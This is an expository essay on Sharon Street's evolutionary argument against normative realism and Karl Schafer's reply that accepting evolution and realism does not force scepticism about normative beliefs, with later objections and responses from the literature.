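# Karl Schafer on whether evolution and moral realism lead to scepticism about all norms

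## What is Street's evolutionary argument against realism?

In *Evolution and Normative Scepticism* (2009), the philosopher Karl Schafer argues that we can accept both that human minds evolved and that some things are good or required whatever anybody's attitudes to them, without having to distrust our judgements about what is good and required. Many philosophers think that accepting both does force us to distrust those judgements. Schafer is mainly responding to Sharon Street's argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006).

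### The terms of the dispute

A normative belief is a belief about what is good, right or required, or about what there is reason to do or believe. Examples are the beliefs that a toothache is a reason to see a dentist and that smoke on a hill is a reason to think something is burning there. Moral beliefs, such as the belief that it is wrong to break a promise for convenience, are one kind of normative belief. People's normative faculties are the psychological capacities with which they form normative beliefs.

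Normative realism is the view that some normative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have on reflection. Evaluative attitudes include desires, approval and disapproval, the unreflective sense that something calls for a response, and normative judgements. Street's example is the truth that Hitler was morally depraved. This truth depends on Hitler's own attitudes in one way, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. But realists think that, given what he did value, he was depraved no matter what anyone, including Hitler himself, thought of him.

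Anti-realism here means the view that any normative truths there are depend on our evaluative attitudes. An anti-realist can still say that some normative judgements are mistaken. Constructivists, for example, are anti-realists who hold that a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's own evaluative standpoint. Street imagines someone who thinks that a stranger's belonging to an "out-group" is a reason to treat the stranger worse. If he would drop this judgement after bringing all his judgements into the best fit with one another (reflective equilibrium), a constructivist can say that he is already wrong, however sincerely he believes it. But the constructivist denies that any standard exists beyond the whole set of attitudes he has or would have on reflection.

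Normative scepticism is the view that we cannot reliably form true normative beliefs, or that we are not justified in those we have. A normative sceptic can allow that cruelty may really be wrong and still deny that anyone can know it.

People rely on their eyes without first investigating where eyes come from, and most philosophers who are not sceptics think this reasonable. An initial entitlement is this kind of justification for relying on a basic faculty before one has any evidence about its origin. Defeat is the loss of a belief's justification through new evidence. In *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, Vavova (2014) gives the example of a patient whose optometrist's tests suggest that he is blue-green colour-blind. He may have been justified in thinking a wall green before the results, but afterwards he no longer is. Evolutionary debunking arguments use facts about natural selection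 much as this example uses the test results. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) defines them as attempts to undermine the justification of evaluative beliefs by citing their evolutionary origins.

### The premise: selection shaped our judgements

Street's premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced the content of human normative judgements. (In 2006 she writes "evaluative" for what she later calls "normative".) She claims only that certain philosophical conclusions follow if the evolutionary facts are roughly as she describes them.

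Across cultures and periods, people judge that an act's benefiting a family member is a reason to do it. The opposite judgement, that this is a reason not to do it, is also conceivable, but creatures that acted on it would tend to leave fewer descendants. Street compares other common judgements with their opposites in the same way, including judgements about one's own survival, returning favours and punishing those who do deliberate harm. She says that if the opposites had predominated, this would have been powerful evidence against her premise. She finds further support in chimpanzees, which seem to feel, in some wordless way, that another's grooming or sharing of food calls for help in return.

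Natural selection requires heritable variation, and whether a person accepts a fully worded judgement about family duty probably owes little to genes. Street therefore argues that selection acted directly on what she calls basic evaluative tendencies. These are unreflective pulls towards a response, such as a bird might feel towards feeding its chicks. They appeared long before language, and for much of our history individual differences in them were plausibly in good part genetic. Considered judgements came later and developed from these tendencies. Street accepts that culture and reflection can take those judgements far from the tendencies. Her argument requires only that, had the tendencies been very different, our considered judgements would have differed in loosely corresponding ways.

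Street's imagined cases make that claim easy to believe. If humans had evolved more like lions, males would often feel required to kill offspring that were not their own, and the mothers would not resent them for long. If humans had evolved more like the social insects, they might value their own survival only so far as it served the community. The moral philosophy of either species would probably not resemble ours. Vavova advises both sides to grant some story of this kind and discuss what it would show.

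### The first horn: no relation to the truth

One option for the realist is to say that these selective pressures have no relation to the independent normative truths. The word "relation" is loose, and Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, states the option more exactly as the claim that selection pushed our judgements away from the truth, or pushed them neither towards it nor away from it.

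Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might arrive, but only by luck, because the wind and tides have nothing to do with where the sailor wants to go. Similarly, selection might have happened to push us towards judgements that are independently true, but that would be a fluke, and an extremely convenient one for the realist. Without it, most of our normative judgements are probably mistaken.

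Street supports the low odds by pointing to the huge number of logically possible normative judgements and truths. Vavova observes that this consideration raises doubts without any evolutionary premise. The evolutionary premise adds that, out of all those possible judgements, evolution steered us towards ones that promoted reproduction. On this horn of the dilemma, that fact gives no reason to expect them to be true.

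A realist may object that reflection has corrected evolution's influence on our values, since people have argued about how to live for thousands of years and have disowned many of the tendencies they were born with. Street accepts that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but replies that we can only assess normative judgements by relying on other normative judgements. Someone who wonders whether partiality to family is justified, for example, has to weigh it against judgements about fairness or need. Nobody can step outside all these judgements and compare them with the truth directly. If selection contaminated our normative judgements as a whole, it also contaminated the ones we use to test the others, so reflection does not reduce the contamination.

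This is a good reply to a realist who has already conceded that the starting stock is mostly off track. But it does not show that the stock is off track, so the argument depends on whether the realist has to concede this. McKay (2023) gives a related defence of the debunker in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, arguing that moral reflection is not autonomous in the way the objection requires.

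### The second horn: selection favoured grasping the truth

The realist can say instead that the fit between our judgements and the truth is no accident. Street thinks this reply is more plausible, and its natural form is what she calls the tracking account. On this account, recognising what they had reason to do helped our ancestors, so selection favoured those who recognised it. Derek Parfit similarly suggested to her in correspondence that selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, much as it favoured giraffes for their long necks.

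That is a hypothesis about the history of a species, so it has to compete with other such hypotheses. Street's alternative is the adaptive link account, on which normative judgements spread because they linked circumstances to useful responses. A reflex links touching a hot surface to pulling the hand away, and a Venus flytrap's mechanism links an insect's visit to closing the leaf. Similarly, the judgement that a favour is a reason to return it links receiving a favour to returning it. Street thinks reflexes and judgements have a similar evolutionary role, though they differ greatly in other ways, since we can question a judgement. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their offspring tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the judgement was true.

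Street compares the two accounts by ordinary scientific standards, beginning with parsimony. The adaptive link account is more parsimonious because it doesn't need the independent normative truths that the tracking account adds to what biologists already believe in.

Street's second standard is clarity. Whether true beliefs help an animal more than false ones depends on what the beliefs are about. An animal gains from noticing a fire in front of it. Most organisms would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and the organs needed to do so would use energy. Normative truths of the kind many realists believe in cannot harm anyone as a fire or a predator can, so the realist must explain what our ancestors gained by perceiving them. Street thinks her argument does not undermine ordinary factual beliefs, or the starting points of science, because the best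 explanation of why we evolved to notice predators, for example, has to mention predators.

The last standard is how much each account explains. The realist has to explain why the truths they believe in coincide so neatly with the judgements that selection would have favoured whether they were true or not. People also show a deep tendency to favour their own group over outsiders, which many now reject on reflection. The adaptive link account can explain this tendency by the fact that it directed help towards relatives and those likely to repay it. The tracking account cannot explain it by its being correct. Both accounts must also explain why there are judgements that humans never make, for instance that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Such a judgement would have been useless or harmful to anyone who made it. It may well also be false, but that does not explain why nobody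 makes it.

The adaptive link account has gaps of its own. Berker points out that it relies on normative judgements motivating us, which is easier to accept for "I have conclusive reason to run" than for "I am permitted but not required to run". He also asks why selection produced judgements at all, when motivation alone might have served the same purpose with fewer resources. Street had raised a version of this question herself and guessed that the answer is that judgement is more flexible than reflex. These gaps mean that the full explanation is more complicated than hers, but they don't obviously give normative truth a part in it.

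Street rejects two further replies. Some realists identify normative facts with natural facts, as water is identical with H₂O, and animals can certainly detect natural facts. Street answers that we must rely on the same judgements that selection has shaped to find out which natural facts are the normative ones, and that it is even less clear how tracking those identities could have benefited our ancestors. Other realists may treat the grasp of normative truth as a by-product of some different capacity, as our ability to do astrophysics presumably is. Street doubts that such a specialised ability could arise by accident, any more than the human eye could. If it grew out of a cruder ability to grasp the same truths, she argues, then that cruder ability needs explaining.

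Street concludes that a realist who asserts any relation between selection and truth must accept the tracking account. Berker disputes this step. Defenders of the third-factor account, a popular reply to Street, also reject it by citing some natural fact that both shaped a judgement and makes it true.

### What the argument covers, and what Street does with scepticism

Street's target is much wider than morality. Her argument threatens the judgement that one has a reason to look after one's own health as much as the judgement that one should not steal. Shafer-Landau notes this breadth in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* before confining himself to the moral case. Street's paper deals with value and reasons for action but leaves aside reasons for belief, although she thinks the argument extends to them.

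Street says that the dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian". Any causal influence on our judgements would raise it if the influence was extensive enough to threaten scepticism and the best explanation of how it worked did not appeal to independent normative truths.

Street finds the sceptical result of the first horn so implausible that she thinks we should give up the realism that leads to it. She thinks anti-realists can accept the adaptive link account unchanged, because on their view normative truth depends on the attitudes that selection helped to produce. Berker objects that she dismisses scepticism without arguing against it. If both horns hold, he says, she has shown that either anti-realism or scepticism is true, which would still be a remarkable result.

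Debunkers disagree about whether to accept scepticism, as Schafer (2016) notes in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments, Explanatory Structure, and Anti-Realism*. Richard Joyce draws the sceptical conclusion about morality. As the lecture notes *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022) reconstruct his argument, we would have evolved to make moral judgements even if they were not true, so they are unjustified. To conclude that they are probably false, he needs the separate premise that moral demands are unlikely to exist. Joyce (2013) later described the most promising debunking argument, in *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, as a modest one that tries to shift the burden of proof. Street wants to escape scepticism and Joyce is prepared to accept it, but both need to infer from a belief's evolutionary origin that it loses its justification. Schafer denies that the realist has to make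 that inference.

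## Why does Schafer think that scepticism does not follow?

Schafer answers Street in two texts. In *Evolution and Normative Scepticism*, published online in 2009 and in print in 2010, he considers several arguments from evolutionary theory and realism to scepticism about normative beliefs, and tries to show where each goes wrong. He returned to the question in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments, Explanatory Structure, and Anti-Realism*, a chapter drafted in 2016 and published in the 2017 collection *Ethical Sentimentalism*. The chapter is mostly about moral beliefs, and Schafer says in a note that its treatment of reliability draws on the earlier paper.

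His target there is what he calls the Argument from Incredibility, which is close to the first horn of Street's dilemma: if realism is true and evolution explains our moral judgements without mentioning moral facts, those judgements are very unlikely to be mostly right. (The chapter also answers a different argument, that accidentally true beliefs cannot be knowledge.)

### Equal trust at the start

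Street does not intend her argument to undermine science, which supplies its premises. In a note to the 2010 paper, Schafer remarks that we would put little faith in scientific theories if we thought the perceptual experiences behind them were as worthless as Street thinks our normative faculties would be if realism were true. So a debunker cannot start from a general principle that nobody may trust a faculty before checking it independently. That principle would also forbid trusting our eyesight, because we cannot check the senses without using them.

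Schafer concludes that the debunker has to grant all our basic faculties an initial entitlement that is equally robust in each case. Someone who gave moral judgement less credit than perception from the outset would be assuming part of what the evolutionary evidence was supposed to show. Schafer borrows Hume's distinction between antecedent scepticism, which comes before any inquiry into our faculties, and consequent scepticism, which responds to what the inquiry finds. Street's argument has to be of the consequent kind, and Schafer takes this to mean that she needs positive evidence that our normative faculties are unreliable.

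Some philosophers take initial entitlement to mean that we may believe from the start that our faculties are reliable. Others take it to mean only that we may use our faculties, and think that beliefs about their reliability come later. Schafer says his argument works on either view.

A debunker might deny that the entitlement is equally robust. People disagree about ethics much more than about what is on the table in front of them, and this could make trust in moral judgement easier to defeat. But that argument would rest on disagreement and have little to do with evolution. Schafer sets aside a related argument, from the variety of possible moral systems, for this reason.

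### Looking for evidence of unreliability

To find out whether selection gave us reliable normative faculties, we must compare what it led us to believe with what is true. But Schafer points out in the 2010 paper that anyone who calls a normative faculty reliable already makes implicit claims about which normative beliefs are likely to be true. So we need to decide whether we may use the normative beliefs we already have in making this comparison.

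If we may use our normative judgements to assess selection's influence, what it favoured fairly closely matches what we think matters. Selection made us responsive to other people's suffering and to whether they return favours, and we think that suffering and reciprocity matter. Schafer adds in the 2010 notes that our ancestors could have developed faculties that ignored such things, but perhaps not easily, because responding to them has obvious evolutionary value. Some of our tendencies, such as favouring our own group, do badly in this comparison. But, as Street herself insists, we use other normative judgements to find this out, so it gives us no reason to distrust all of them at once.

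If we may not use our normative beliefs, we are left knowing that selection made us sensitive to certain natural facts, such as injuries to our children. Schafer argues that we then have no reason to think either that this influence distorts our judgement or that it leads us to the truth. To decide, we would need a view about whether injuries to children matter, and we have put all such views aside.

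The favourable result in the first case isn't very impressive, because the background beliefs come from the same faculties that we are examining. Schafer himself says it would be very surprising if the two conflicted across the board. But he doesn't need the agreement to raise our confidence. He starts from the initial entitlement and needs only that neither way of examining the faculties produces enough evidence to defeat it.

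Street's image of a boat drifting towards Bermuda suggests a quicker argument for scepticism. Evolutionary theory gives us no reason to believe that our normative faculties developed in a way that was sensitive to whether they would be reliable. So it seems that we have no reason to believe this at all, and that we should expect to have missed the truth, much as the sailor should expect to miss the island.

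In note 22 of the 2010 paper, Schafer accepts the premise about evolutionary theory but rejects the inference. Chemistry alone gives us no reason to believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, but we have plenty of other reasons to believe it. Similarly, evolutionary theory is only part of what we have to go on. The debunker has granted that we are also initially entitled to treat our normative faculties as reliable. Schafer says this entitlement is undefeated unless evolutionary theory gives us some reason to think the faculties are unlikely to be reliable. We can then use it as a basis for believing that the faculties developed in a way that was sensitive, directly or indirectly, to their reliability.

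Schafer thinks that we can look at what selection led us to care about, see that much of it matters, and conclude that selection led us in the right direction. It may seem odd to draw a conclusion about the history of a species from trust in our own judgement, but a sailor who sees Bermuda can reasonably conclude that the wind was blowing the right way, even if he knows no meteorology. Street would reply that selection also shaped our idea of what matters, as if the wind had shaped the sailor's idea of what Bermuda looks like. If she is right, we can't use our judgement to settle whether selection led us in the right direction, but it doesn't follow that selection led us astray.

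### Martians and random beliefs

We often do stop trusting a belief when we learn where it came from, and Schafer has to explain why these cases differ from the evolutionary one. He discusses an example from the philosopher Dustin Locke, whose *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* (2014) rejects replies like Schafer's as unacceptable in principle. Jack sees a streak in a physics experiment and believes that a proton caused it. He then learns that he was never trained as a physicist. Martians brainwashed him to connect such streaks with protons because they liked the sound of the word "proton". Jack should obviously stop trusting his disposition to form these beliefs.

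Schafer agrees, and explains the result by Jack's background knowledge. Jack presumably has a great deal of evidence that dispositions to form beliefs about the physical world are reliable only when they have certain kinds of causes, and a Martian's taste in words is not one of them. He can keep this knowledge while giving up his belief about protons. A debunker can likewise argue against some moral judgements by relying on others. But a debunker who targets every moral judgement at once has no moral knowledge left to rely on.

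Locke answers that we could generalise from empirical cases. We have learned a lot about when perception, memory and testimony go wrong, and perhaps we can infer from this when any faculty is likely to go wrong, including a moral one. We would then need no moral premises. Schafer replies that the analogy is open to dispute, because the realist will say that we do not come to know moral truths in the way we come to know what we see.

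This short reply shows that a realist can consistently reject the generalisation, but a neutral reader may still think that what holds for every faculty we have been able to check probably holds for the others. To be more convincing, the realist would have to explain how we come to know moral truths, and why the causes that undermine empirical beliefs don't matter in the moral case.

Schafer's other case includes no such background knowledge. Suppose I learn that a random process implanted my basic moral beliefs, and that it has a fixed 10% chance of producing true ones. I should clearly lose my confidence in them. Schafer says that evolution, unlike this process, isn't random, and that we don't know it has a low chance of producing true moral beliefs. He thinks current evolutionary work suggests that creatures like us would probably develop similar moral faculties from a fairly wide range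 of starting points.

The lack of randomness can't help the realist much. Even if a deep law of Martian psychology made the Martians in Locke's story love the word "proton", so that Jack was bound to end up with his belief, he should still give it up. A process can also lead to the same false belief every time. A more important difference is that we know the chance of success in the random case but not in the evolutionary one. Schafer thinks that to estimate it in the evolutionary case we would have to use some normative beliefs, which the debunker has told us not to do.

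### The charge of coincidence

The debunker may now admit to using a normative premise but insist that it is minimal. According to Schafer, the debunker will say that a realist's explanation of why our moral beliefs are mostly true has to have two parts. One is a natural history of why we came to treat certain things, such as pain, as mattering. The other is a set of claims that those things really do matter, which ultimately rest on basic moral facts that have no further explanation. The realist is then left with an unexplained link between what selection made us respond to and what is morally important, and that link is a happy coincidence. To reach scepticism, the debunker only has to add that such coincidences are very unlikely.

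Schafer takes this argument seriously. In a note to the 2010 paper, he defends Street against the suggestion that she crudely assumes a faculty can track only what it evolved to track. He thinks her real point is the coincidence. In the chapter, he also accepts that unexplained links are somewhat unlikely before we look at the evidence, since otherwise scientists would have no reason to prefer theories that explain more.

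But he thinks debunkers greatly exaggerate how much this coincidence matters. Nearly every theory of the world ends in some basic connections that it does not explain, though he makes exceptions for theism and perhaps for Spinoza. We should therefore compare whole theories by everything they explain, not only by how well they explain our moral reliability. The realist may also need very few basic connections, and "pain is bad" is not an implausible one. Schafer concludes that the coincidence should lower our confidence in our moral faculties somewhat, but not so much that they lose all weight as evidence.

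He gives no figures, so these are invented for illustration. Suppose a woman is 80% confident that her moral faculties are reliable, or odds of 4 to 1. She then learns that they have a purely natural explanation, and she thinks this discovery is twice as likely if they are unreliable as if they are reliable. By Bayes' theorem she should halve her odds to 2 to 1, or about 67%. For her confidence to fall from 80% to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the discovery would have to be 36 times as likely if her faculties were unreliable as if they were reliable.

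Put in these terms, Schafer's complaint is that the debunker gives us a reason to lower our odds but treats it as a reason to lower them enormously. But small reductions add up. If the woman made a second, independent discovery of the same strength, her probability would fall to 50%, and she could hardly go on saying that her faculties are reliable. It is also not obvious how she should choose between 2 and 36. She would have to judge how often creatures with an evolutionary history like ours arrive at the moral truth, and it is hard to see how she could do this without any moral beliefs.

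A debunker may object that the problem is worse than a lack of explanation, because the realist has to believe that two unrelated things are reliably correlated. Schafer answers this in note 29 of the 2010 paper, using the example of pain. A realist who thinks that pain is objectively bad can say that a state is bad because it is painful. If so, pain and badness are related, since one explains the other. There is no further explanation of why pain makes a state bad, but the same is true of any fundamental principle.

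This seems right about pain and badness. But Street was worried about a coincidence between our beliefs and the truth, and the example helps with that only if pain also explains why we believe that pain is bad. Realists who offer third-factor accounts say that something like this is true. Bhogal, in *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?*, argues that the match would still be a coincidence. He gives the example of a boy whose ball bounces off one balcony and then another. Each balcony has a piano, and the ball hits the high A on both. The first strike helped to cause the second, but it is still a coincidence that the notes were the same, because the best explanation of the match just repeats the explanation of how the ball came to hit each key. Bhogal thinks that the realist's account similarly explains why we have each moral belief and why each moral fact holds, but adds nothing about why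 they agree.

Bhogal also points out that scientists take such matches seriously. The background radiation left over from the early universe has almost the same temperature everywhere, including in regions that, on older versions of the Big Bang theory, were too far apart ever to have interacted. Physicists treated this as a powerful reason to reject those versions. This is some evidence that an unexplained match can count against a theory more than Schafer suggests. But the physicists had a rival theory that explained the match, and Bhogal concludes only that we have reason to give up either realism or the claim that our moral beliefs match the truth. Schafer could accept that and still deny that the reason is decisive.

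### An objection that grants the entitlement

The argument so far assumes that we keep an entitlement until someone produces evidence of unreliability. Korman and Locke (2020) deny this in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*. Their objection to Schafer's starting point is the strongest because it concedes so much to him. They agree that we have a default entitlement to our moral beliefs, and that realists may rely on those beliefs in their own defence without begging the question. But they think that a realist like Schafer loses the entitlement by admitting that moral facts neither explain our moral beliefs nor are explained by them.

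Suppose you ask a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives chance answers, which of your friends has a crush on you. When you realise that your friends' feelings had no influence on its answers, you should drop the beliefs you formed. Korman and Locke hold that this realisation defeats the beliefs by itself, even without evidence that they are probably false or unreliable. It takes away your reasons for them and leaves you with no idea who has a crush on you. If the realist's admission has the same effect, then the debunker doesn't need the evidence of unreliability that Schafer asks for, and it doesn't matter whether the coincidence contributes a factor of 2 or of 36.

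To show that unreliability is not what matters, they imagine how Jack might defend his belief. He reasons that protons do cause such streaks, that this is a law of nature, and that the Martians were bound to give him this belief, so he could not easily have been wrong. Nobody would accept this defence, although it resembles what the realist says about morality. Schafer can still reply that Jack's knowledge of physics and psychology gives him ordinary evidence against his disposition.

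That reply is harder to give in another of their cases, in which Neora believes in an all-powerful deity because of clear and distinct intuitions. She then learns that she is in a computer simulation whose designers could produce conscious inhabitants only by giving them a strong disposition to believe in such a being. If a deity exists, it had nothing to do with her belief. Neora should surely suspend judgement, but she doesn't seem to have independent knowledge about when intuitions about deities are reliable.

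Korman and Locke have more difficulty stating the rule that these cases are supposed to illustrate. The rule can't require us to give up every belief that neither explains nor is explained by the fact it is about, because someone who sees a fire in the fireplace may reasonably believe that smoke is coming out of the chimney, although the smoke did not cause the belief. They therefore propose that a belief needs an explanatory connection only with some facts in the same domain, such as earlier smoke from other chimneys. But they admit they have no account of what a domain is. If the future counts as one, we would have to suspend judgement about where the sun will set tomorrow. *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* distinguishes a narrow and a wide reading of the rule, and argues that the narrow one is implausible and the wide one does not threaten non-naturalist realism. Bhogal reports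 that Korman and Locke have since replaced the appeal to domains with another principle.

These problems do not weaken the objection much. We can recognise that Neora has lost her justification before anyone has found the correct general rule, just as people could recognise bad arguments before they had formal logic. *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2021) describes a case that is even closer to the moral one. Explorers meet aliens who resemble us in most ways, including having science and ethics, but who feel obliged never to enter certain forests. When asked why, they say that the forests are forbidden. The explorers work out that radioactive deposits once lay there and damaged reproductive cells, so selection favoured ancestors who kept away. Koon thinks that once the aliens learn this, they are no longer justified in believing that the forests are really forbidden.

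This case is difficult for Schafer. The aliens' faculty is normative, and it evolved by a process that was not random. If they use their beliefs about the forests to judge the faculty, it looks sound, but if they set those beliefs aside, they seem to have no way to judge it. By his reasoning, they should apparently lose at most some of their confidence.

A defender of Schafer could answer that the aliens can draw on the rest of their ethics. They can ask whether entering a forest makes anyone suffer or breaks a promise, and they will find nothing that would make it wrong. The case would then be one of the limited debunking arguments that Schafer accepts, in which we use some normative beliefs to reject others. But this answer would not work for aliens whose only ethical beliefs were rules about the forests. Koon's argument would apply to them too, and they are in some ways a better comparison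 for us, since Street's argument is directed at all our normative beliefs together.

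## Could the argument be confined to realism?

Street wants her argument to undermine realism without undermining anti-realism, biology or ordinary standards of reasoning. If it undermines these too, it gives us no special reason to abandon realism, even if Schafer's reply about initial entitlement fails.

### The anti-realist's basic principles

In two notes to *Evolution and Normative Scepticism*, Schafer doubts that anti-realists do better than realists on the charge of coincidence, because they also have to start from principles that connect our attitudes to what is good or required. These principles have much the same structure as the realist's claim that pain is bad, since each links a natural fact to a normative one and nothing further explains the link. He adds that we would need a particular anti-realist theory to compare it properly with realism.

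Schafer's later chapter uses a deliberately simple principle, which he calls Approval, to test an argument about knowledge. According to Approval, things are valuable because we approve of them. Most philosophers agree that someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock does not know the time. Some debunkers turn this into a strict requirement. On their view, to know something, a person must use a reliable method, and there must be an explanatory connection between the method's reliability and her use of it. Its reliability might explain why she uses it, her use of it might explain its reliability, or something else might explain both.

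Realists who think that our moral judgements have a purely natural explanation cannot meet this requirement for the most basic moral truths. On their view, moral facts don't explain why we use the methods we do, and our using those methods doesn't make the basic moral facts what they are. So nobody could know that pain is bad. (Schafer notes that we might still know less basic moral truths, and that a realist could settle for those.)

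An anti-realist who accepts Approval can easily explain how we know that kindness is good, because our approval of kindness both leads us to believe this and makes it true. But this doesn't explain how anyone knows Approval itself. Approval is a philosophical principle that plays no part in the natural history of the mind, so it doesn't explain why philosophers think about value as they do, and their thinking doesn't make it true. The anti-realist could look for a deeper fact that explains Approval, but the same question would arise about that fact, and so on without end. Schafer also considers treating Approval as part of the meaning of our concepts, but replies that we could then ask how we know the facts about meaning.

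He concludes that we should reject the strict requirement and keep two weaker ones. The believer's method must be reliable, and the believer must deserve credit for the truth of the belief. Suppose John adopts a complicated method only because a tabloid recommended it, and the method happens to work. He doesn't gain knowledge by using it, since he relied on a bad method to choose a good one. But nobody chooses a basic faculty in this way. Schafer thinks that if people had an innate and highly reliable faculty for moral judgement, they would deserve credit for the truths they reached with it, even if its reliability originated in a cosmic accident early in the history of the species.

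Schafer admits that not everyone will share this intuition, and the aliens who feel obliged to stay out of certain forests make it harder to share. Suppose it really were wrong to enter those forests, for some reason unconnected with the radioactivity that made their ancestors avoid them. The aliens would be using a basic faculty that was right every time, but it seems odd to say they knew that entering was wrong. A debunker can use the strict requirement to explain why they didn't. But by that requirement nobody knows Approval either, so the comparison with anti-realism still holds even if Schafer's own account of knowledge is wrong.

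### Third-factor accounts

Other realists try to supply the missing connection with third-factor accounts. If a colleague intends to stay at home tomorrow and tells me so, I will correctly believe that she will stay at home. Neither my belief nor her absence causes the other, but their match is no coincidence, because her intention explains both. Third-factor accounts have the same structure, except that one of the two links isn't causal.

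David Enoch's version starts from the claim that survival is at least somewhat good. Feeding children helps them survive, which explains why selection favoured ancestors inclined to judge that we should feed our children. If survival is good, the same fact also helps make feeding them the right thing to do. Erik Wielenberg starts instead from the claim that creatures like us have rights. Berker points out that the third factor need only tend to produce the judgement and tend to make it true, since the realist claims only that we are fairly reliable.

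Street objects that these accounts are "trivially question-begging". Selection would have led us to think survival good whether or not it was, so a realist who assumes that it is good has only restated the coincidence. She also objects that her dilemma applies to the principles these accounts rely on. Enoch relies on a principle about what makes acts good, and selection has presumably influenced our acceptance of that principle too. The realist therefore seems to face the same dilemma again, this time about whether selection pushed us towards the true principle.

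### Does Street's own view escape?

Berker argues that both objections apply equally to Street's constructivism. Roughly, Street holds that if someone judges that they have conclusive reason to do something, and doing it doesn't conflict with anything they more deeply judge they have reason to do, then their judgement makes it true that they have conclusive reason to do it. Most such judgements will therefore be correct whatever their evolutionary history.

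This explanation covers only people's judgements about their own present reasons. If Ann judges that Bob has a reason to give up smoking, on Street's view whether she is right depends on Bob's attitudes, which are independent of Ann's mind. Shared ancestry might make Ann's judgements about Bob match Bob's judgements about himself. But people disagree a great deal about reasons, and Street also makes judgements about imaginary creatures with quite different histories.

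In later work Street sometimes suggests another explanation, in which Ann finds out what Bob judges and uses the constructivist principle to work out what reasons he has. Berker replies that a realist can do the same. Someone who knows that pain is bad can find out by ordinary means whether a treatment hurts, and infer that it is bad in that respect. Both inferences require knowing the principle, whether or not it mentions attitudes. If the realist begs the question by assuming such a principle, so does Street, and her dilemma arises for her principle as well.

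Street anticipated this. She imagines an alien investigator who has normative concepts and very different values from ours, but who reaches anti-realism by the same reasoning she does. If that is possible, the case for anti-realism doesn't depend on the values that evolution gave us.

Berker doubts that the alien could become an anti-realist without relying on any values. The Darwinian dilemma relies on judgements about what makes an explanation good and why it matters whether our beliefs track the truth. Street also has to defend the consequence that a perfectly consistent Caligula could have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. If the alien were more certain that Caligula has no such reason than of any other normative claim, it would not become an anti-realist.

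The details of constructivism raise the same problem. In one of Street's examples, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli and conclusive reason to live a long life. She does not know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street says that the more deeply held judgement takes precedence, and that its depth depends on how strongly Beth holds it and how central it is to her other judgements. Two people could understand all the concepts involved and still disagree about how to weigh strength against centrality. Berker thinks they could settle this only by making further normative judgements.

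Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, answers Berker in a note. He says we have no idea which psychological capacities produce a constructivist's beliefs about what grounds moral facts, or whether selection shaped those capacities for anything. By contrast, he says, the realist's belief that pain makes things bad pretty obviously comes from our moral instincts. This is a fair reply to a purely evolutionary version of Berker's argument. But Street says that her dilemma doesn't depend on Darwin, and the strict requirement on knowledge is a problem for Approval whatever the psychological origins of our belief in it.

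### Tables and chairs

Street thinks that perception can pass a test that morality, as realists understand it, fails. She contrasts two ways of defending our beliefs about medium-sized objects. In the first, which is trivial, someone looks around, sees six chairs, a laptop and a table, remembers that evolution gave her the capacity to see them, and concludes that the capacity is reliable. In the second, she reasons that such objects can injure us, feed us or eat us, so creatures who detected them accurately tended to leave more descendants, and we are among those descendants. Street admits that this reasoning also relies on perception in the end, but thinks it still gives us good reason to trust our eyes. She thinks third-factor accounts are like the trivial defence.

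Berker thinks they are more like the informative one, because they combine several particular claims to explain how we came to be reliable. He also thinks the informative defence is worthless. Suppose we find a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history, and it contains a story about how people checked all such books and destroyed the inaccurate ones. The story gives us no reason to trust the book.

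This seems to underrate perception. Anyone can write such a story into a book, but biologists who investigated the senses might have found them unreliable. They could not have found them completely worthless, since this would have destroyed their own evidence. In a note to the 2010 paper, Schafer compares this limit to the grading of a professor who is too kind to give anything below a C, though an A from him is still evidence of good work.

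So Street can probably keep her informative defence, and a realist can say that some of our moral beliefs have passed a similar test while others, such as the belief that we should favour our own group, have failed it. But the story about predators explains why it helped our ancestors to be accurate about predators, whereas Enoch's story explains why it helped them to value survival and then adds that survival is valuable, so the truth of the belief had no part in making it useful.

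### Reasons for belief

The same difference appears within our thinking about evidence. In 2009 Street extended her argument to reasons for belief, in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons*. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, illustrates this with tigers. We think that if every tiger met so far has eaten meat, this is a reason to believe that the next one will. Selection favoured creatures who formed beliefs in this way because they ended up with roughly true beliefs about tigers. It didn't matter whether they were also right about an independent fact about what counts as a reason. Street concludes that realism about reasons for belief leads to scepticism too. She is willing to give up this realism because she is a constructivist about these reasons as well.

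Vavova thinks that an argument this ambitious cannot work. It is supposed to give us a reason to distrust all our beliefs about reasons for belief, but we can't recognise it as a reason without trusting some of them. Street can reply that she accepts scepticism only for the sake of argument, to show that realism leads to something absurd. Vavova answers that Street must still show that scepticism follows, which requires some view about evidence.

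Koon replies with the case of Eric, who has just formed opinions on several difficult moral questions when he learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all normative reasoning, including reasoning about evidence. Eric decides that he should give up his new moral opinions. If Vavova's objection worked, it seems he should keep them, because the drug has also affected his judgement about how to respond to such evidence. That is plainly the wrong result, because losing confidence in one's standards of evidence doesn't restore confidence in anything else. Koon thinks Eric should suspend judgement on both his moral opinions and his standards of evidence.

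Koon also points out that most debunkers aren't realists about reasons for belief, so they can keep using their own standards. He accepts that an argument that defeated moral realism would probably defeat realism about reasons for belief too, and he is willing to give up both.

Eric's case shows that an argument can have force against someone who can no longer fully trust the principles behind it. But Koon stipulates that Eric can still learn about the drug despite its effects, and that he can read on the bottle what it does. We have no such label for natural selection, so someone has to work out that it distorts moral judgement, and Vavova thinks no debunker can do this.

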